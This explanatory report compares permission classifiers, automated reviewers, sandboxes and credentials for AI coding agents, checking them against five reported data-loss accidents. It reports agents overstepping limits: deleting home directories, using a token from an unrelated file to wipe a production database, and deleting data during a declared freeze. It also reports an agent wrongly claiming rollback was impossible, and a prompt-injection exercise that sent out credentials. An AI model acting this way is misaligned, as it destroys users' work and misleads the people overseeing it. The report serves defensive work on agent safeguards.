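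AmPermBench tests this problem in 128 scenarios, with tasks such as cleaning up branches and restarting services. The scenarios vary in how specific the request is, how much the action could affect and how risky the environment is. Some of the 253 actions that Claude Code took never reached the classifier, because auto mode doesn't review ordinary edits in the project. Among the types of action that auto mode does review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones, according to BestHub. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer versions may do better. It's also a stress test with deliberately vague requests, so users who write precise ones should expect fewer misses.

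Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use from May to June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

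This supports the tester study, but users chose their own modes, and people who stay with manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

Results on prompt injection are harder to credit to auto mode. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without permission checks, Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attempts on average, which left auto mode little to block.

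### Codex's automated reviewer

Codex has a similar option called Auto-review. When a command needs to go beyond the sandbox, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow it, instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this a "reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice from Anthropic about what to show the reviewer. Along with the request, OpenAI's reviewer gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs, and it can run its own read-only checks. This gives it more information, but also exposes it more to injected text and to the agent's own account of what it's doing.

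After a refusal, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to use a workaround to get the same result. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

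These numbers measure convenience, since nobody knows how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues tested safety on synthetic cases, in which the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's intent and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the second figure to 90.2%, although they consider most of those misses minor. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer in their own testing, and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

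Trajectory Labs also tested Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The sandbox probably accounts for part of the difference, because Full Access removes the sandbox as well as the review. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

Without any specific rules, the three familiar commands go to different reviewers. The Codex column assumes the default workspace profile.

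| Command | Claude Code, Manual mode | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git apply fix.patch`, for source files | The user decides | The classifier decides, and probably approves a local change | It runs in the sandbox without review |
| `git reset --hard` | The user decides | The classifier blocks it by default | It fails in the sandbox, and the reviewer decides if the agent requests more access |
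| `python3 scripts/report.py` | The user decides | The classifier decides | It runs in the sandbox without review |

### How much a sandbox reduces the prompts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use of Claude Code. Haugland's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026) reports that sandboxed agents in the Cursor editor stop 40% less often than agents without a sandbox. The companies counted different things in different products, so the figures don't show which sandbox is better. Most of the remaining requests in Cursor are for internet access, which suggests that the number of requests depends a lot on how often a project needs the network.

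The reduction also requires changes to the harness. In Cursor's tests, agents kept repeating a command that the sandbox had blocked. Haugland and colleagues changed the error output to show which limit had blocked the command and, in some cases, to suggest asking for more access. Agents then recovered much better.

Fewer prompts don't always make an agent safer, because a sandbox can remove a prompt that was worth showing. The macOS policy that Haugland shows protects Git's configuration and hooks but not the rest of `.git`, so a hard reset could probably run without a prompt. Zed, another code editor, blocks all writes to `.git` by default, much as Codex does.

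### Which decisions to leave to a person

Developers often suggest reserving human approval for rare, irreversible steps. A person may know things that no classifier can, such as whether uncommitted edits are an afternoon's work or leftovers from a failed attempt. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The tester study gives this position only limited support, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Making prompts rarer may therefore not be enough. People might stop more dangerous commands if the prompts for them looked different from routine ones and showed the effect, such as the names of the files a hard reset would overwrite. That's a reasonable guess from the research on uninformative prompts, but the tester study didn't try it.

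Experienced users seem to prefer interrupting the agent to approving each action. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting works when the agent is heading in the wrong direction over several minutes, but it can't prevent a hard reset, which finishes before anyone can react.

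A classifier is a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise approve everything or turn the prompts off. Anthropic concedes that it's "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command. Careful code reviewers don't necessarily do that. Most of the careful reviewers Wu and colleagues surveyed often approved at least one type of action without close review.

Limits that apply without asking the user are the best protection against an attacker, because they don't depend on anyone's judgement. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code that hid an instruction to send out cloud credentials. Claude Code complied in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that looks for the user's intent had no basis for flagging the instruction, since it came from the user. Blocking access to the credentials or to the outside address would have stopped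 the attack every time.

But a fixed limit can't block only the unwanted changes to a file the agent is allowed to edit. It therefore makes sense to set up the sandbox first, so that patches and interpreters can run inside it without approval prompts, and to use a classifier for requests to go beyond it. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its own staff, plus rules that let a few read-only commands run outside the sandbox. It is then best to have a person review only the few actions that no backup can undo. A hard reset needn't be one of them if the developer commits before the session starts.

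## Five accidents checked against the controls

Five widely reported accidents between July 2025 and September 2026 illustrate what the controls have to handle. In each one, a coding agent deleted far more than its user wanted. None involved a patch, a hard reset or an attacker.

This section compares each accident with five controls: a deny rule on the deletion command `rm`, deny rules on interpreters, a sandbox that allows writes only in the workspace, a read-only `.git` directory, and a credential with narrow rights. Nobody seems to have repeated the accidents with these controls in place, so whether a control would have prevented an accident is an inference from published accounts, which come mostly from the people who lost the data.

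### A command that included the home directory

In December 2025, a developer asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository. The agent ran `rm -rf` on three project folders and on `~/`, the user's home directory. The developer described the result in a Reddit post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, and Willison (2025) relayed the command.

The evidence is thin, consisting of the developer's post and a reply in which Claude identified the command in the log. But similar reports make the account easier to believe. Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, describes an October 2025 bug report by the developer Mike Wolak, who lost every file he owned on a Linux system when Claude Code ran a deletion starting from the root directory. Wolak hadn't switched off the approval prompts.

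A deny rule for `rm *` would have blocked the December command, because its text began with `rm`. The developer would then have had to delete the three folders by hand, which is little work. Deny rules on interpreters would have made no difference, since the agent didn't use an interpreter. A narrow credential wouldn't have helped either, because the files were on the developer's disk and the command ran with the developer's rights.

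A workspace sandbox would have saved the rest of the home directory but probably not the project. Developers usually keep their repositories under the home directory, so a command that deletes everything there also reaches the workspace, where the sandbox lets it write. Docker concedes that the same command would wipe the workspace in its product, but says the workspace can be reproduced from the source repository. That's true only of committed work that still exists somewhere else. Discarding the sandbox doesn't restore uncommitted edits in a folder it shared with the host. A read-only `.git` would at least have kept the project's committed files recoverable.

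### Deletions inside a script

In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory to a test of deletion safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he was tired of agents leaving files behind in `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files. He asked Claude to write a script that would give each agent its own folder there and clean up afterwards. The accident then happened in three steps:

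1. Claude tested whether the script would recognize `/tmp` and the home directory as dangerous targets. It did.
2. The test finished with a cleanup step of its own, which reused the variable from the test.
3. That variable held the path of the home directory, so the cleanup deleted it.

By the time Guillemot stopped the process, it had deleted 700 GB of data, including a week's work. Tom's Hardware suggests that an automatic switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, contributed to the mistake. This is speculation, since a stronger model can also reuse a variable name.

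In the September 2026 accident, a developer working on a larger project had asked Claude Code for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock options. The first ten went well. The last required rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing changes, and the developer had told the agent to leave the original files alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*.

The project's script, `build_mirror.py`, couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a separate cleanup script. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to another location on the disk. The cleanup script followed these junctions into the live project and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 were old mirror files that were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were live files. The script also deleted the parts of `.git` that hold the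 project's history and the contents of its files.

The agent's script included a guard against the danger, but the guard was incomplete. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech news report, says it covered symbolic links but not junctions. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* says it covered the junctions themselves but not the folders nested below them. It's hard to tell which is right, because the only source for the story is a Reddit post that has since been deleted. The evidence for Guillemot's accident is also his own account, though he gave his name.

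A deny rule on `rm` wouldn't have stopped the September deletion, because it would have checked only the command that started the Python script, not the deletions inside it. In the August accident, the rule would have worked only if the agent ran the cleanup step directly in the shell rather than from a script file.

A deny rule for Python would probably have stopped the September script, but it would also have blocked much of the task, because the project's own tool for building the mirror was also written in Python. A developer doing this work would probably have removed the rule before the accident. The rule's effect on the August test depends on which language the test used.

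### What counted as the workspace

A workspace sandbox would have stopped most of the August deletion if Guillemot had started the session in a project folder rather than the home directory. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex. Sottiaux says this happened most often in full access mode, without the sandbox or Auto-review. The model would try to point the home directory variable at a temporary folder, make a mistake, and delete the real home directory. This is the best evidence for the sandbox in any of these reports, because OpenAI investigated several cases.

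In September, the sandbox's effect would have depended on where its boundary was. If the workspace had contained only the mirror, the live files would have been outside the writable area, and the operating system should have blocked their deletion even when the script reached them through a junction. But the agent was repairing the project's tools, so its workspace may well have been the live project. In that case, all 48,218 deletions were inside the writable area.

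The developer could have avoided this by starting the session in the mirror or by making the live files read-only. The operating system would then have enforced "Leave the originals alone". Instead, protecting the originals depended on the agent both following the instruction and writing a correct script.

A read-only `.git` would have preserved the project's history, but Git could have restored at most about 15% of the 48,218 files. Git can restore only files it tracks, and its index, which was intact after the accident, listed 7,221 paths, according to Centrum.cz. Some of the other files may have been Git's own records, and others were perhaps market data intentionally left out of version control.

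The same limit applies to the advice the developer got from Reddit, which was mostly to push to GitHub more often. Pushing protects only what is in the repository, and most of these files apparently weren't in it.

### Deletions on a server

The other two accidents destroyed databases on a hosting company's servers. The evidence for these two is the strongest, because the company confirmed what happened in both cases.

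PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. PocketOS's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. The agent found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete the volume with a single request. Within nine seconds, PocketOS had lost its production database and the backups stored with it.

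Railway's account, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main points. The agent found a long-lived token on disk, and Railway's server carried out the deletion immediately, as it would have for any program with a valid token.

A file sandbox, a read-only `.git` and a deny rule on `rm` would not have stopped this request, because it changed no files on the developer's computer. The agent used `curl`, so a deny rule on `curl` would have matched the request. Cutting off network access would also have worked, and restricting file reads to the workspace might have, if the token was in a file outside it.

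The agent also had a written rule against running destructive Git commands, such as a force push or a hard reset, unless the user asked for them. It quoted this rule when Crane asked for an explanation. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but Crane says the quotation fits both Cursor's published instructions and the project's own. The agent deleted a database, which is much worse than a hard reset but was not one of the commands the rule named.

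The most suitable control here is a narrow credential, but one would have been hard to get. Crane had made the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. He complains that Railway's tokens had no limits. Abdelwahab replies that tokens for a single workspace or project did exist, but concedes that the process for creating tokens made it easy to end up with the broadest kind.

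Using a project token, the narrowest kind, might not have prevented the deletion. According to The Daily WTF, a website about programming mishaps, a project token can do anything within one environment. A token limited to staging presumably couldn't have deleted the production volume. But a token for changing the production domains could have, because Railway had no permission for domains alone. The remaining option was to keep the token where the agent couldn't read it.

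The Replit accident of July 2025 was also a problem of access to live data. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app by describing it to Replit's agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he had declared a freeze and told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. The agent still deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025).

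SaaStr says the biggest problem was that the app used one database for both development and live data. None of the file controls would have helped. A narrow credential would have helped only if the development and live databases had been separate, because the agent had to change the development database to do its job.

Replit made that change and now gives a published app its own production database, separate from the development database. SaaStr reports that the agent can reach only the development database by default. Replit also announced a mode for planning without changing code. SaaStr doubts that this mode enforces a freeze, but a freeze matters much less when the agent can't reach the live records.

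### The five controls side by side

The table gives the likely effect of each control on its own.

| Accident | Deny rule on `rm` | Denied interpreters | Workspace sandbox | Read-only `.git` | Narrow credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No effect | Probably no effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents the loss, but only with separate databases |
| Claude Code, December 2025 | Prevents it | No effect | Saves files outside the workspace | Saves the project's committed files | No effect |
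| PocketOS, April 2026 | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents it if the token can't delete production volumes |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Works only if the cleanup ran directly in the shell | Depends on the test's language | Saves files outside the workspace | Saves committed files in the workspace | No effect |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | No effect | Probably prevents it, but also blocks much of the task | Works only if the live files were outside the workspace | Saves tracked files, a small share of the total | No effect |

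The deny rule on `rm` clearly prevents only one of the five accidents, even though nobody was trying to get past it. An agent often writes a small script because it's a convenient way to do the job, and the rule doesn't block the script's deletions.

The sandbox and the narrow credential protect against different accidents, so a developer whose agent can reach both local files and live servers needs both. Neither protects the files in the workspace, so the developer also needs a copy of them.

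### Copies that the agent can't delete

A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it along with the original. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) notes about the September accident that a local Git repository isn't an independent backup, because one destructive operation can damage both the files and their history. Committing before the session protects against a hard reset, but not against a script that also deletes `.git`. Protecting against that requires commits on another machine, where the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete them.

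PocketOS's backups failed for the same reason. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. He first restored a three-month-old copy and spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, though Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the recovered data came from there.

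A delay before permanent deletion can provide some of the protection of a backup. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but not one made through its API. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident, and in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) an employee explained that API deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS accident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. With that delay, the nine-second deletion would have caused an outage rather than a permanent loss, as long as somebody noticed within two days and the agent's token couldn't cancel the delay.

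The three accidents on developers' own computers ended less well:

- Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other leftovers, but he had no daily backup. One would have limited his loss to about a day's work.
- The September developer had no remote copy. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*, a Turkish report, found no definite information on how much came back.
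- In the December case, Docker says that the Mac's solid-state drive had already cleared the deleted blocks, so recovery software had nothing to find.

Docker also describes a case where an outside copy worked. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office tasks, deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop. It bypassed the Mac's Trash, but the owner got the photos back because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Without that retention period, synchronization could have removed the cloud copies too. An agent without a sandbox can also delete the contents of a backup drive that is always plugged in.

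It also helps to learn how to restore a backup before an accident happens. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register reports that he tried a rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation had already described a rollback that included database changes. That rollback applied to the development environment, so the shared database that put the live records at risk may also have made them recoverable.

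Backups don't contain anything newer than the last copy, can't undo a leak, and take time to restore. PocketOS got its data back after three days, but on the first day people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings.

### Why these cases give no rates

People report accidents but rarely report deletions that a deny rule or sandbox prevented, so the five cases can't show how often agents destroy data or how often each control works. A longer list would have the same problem. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) counts at least ten documented incidents with six tools between October 2024 and February 2026, but gives no number of sessions to compare them with. Claude Code appears in three of the five accidents here, which could simply reflect how many people use it or how readily the press covers it.

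Developers whose sandbox prevented an accident had none to report, so the reported accidents come mostly from people with weak controls or none. The table is therefore more useful for finding gaps in a setup than for estimating how much risk a control removes.

Accidents can extend beyond the loss of the user's own data. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems, in Anthropic's case through misconfigured evaluations.

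Some reports are also wrong about which program caused the damage. One developer claimed that Claude Code repeatedly hard-reset a repository, destroying uncommitted changes. The developer withdrew the claim in an update that readers quoted on Hacker News, explaining that a tool of their own, which they were testing on the same machine, had reset the directory each time it checked for updates.
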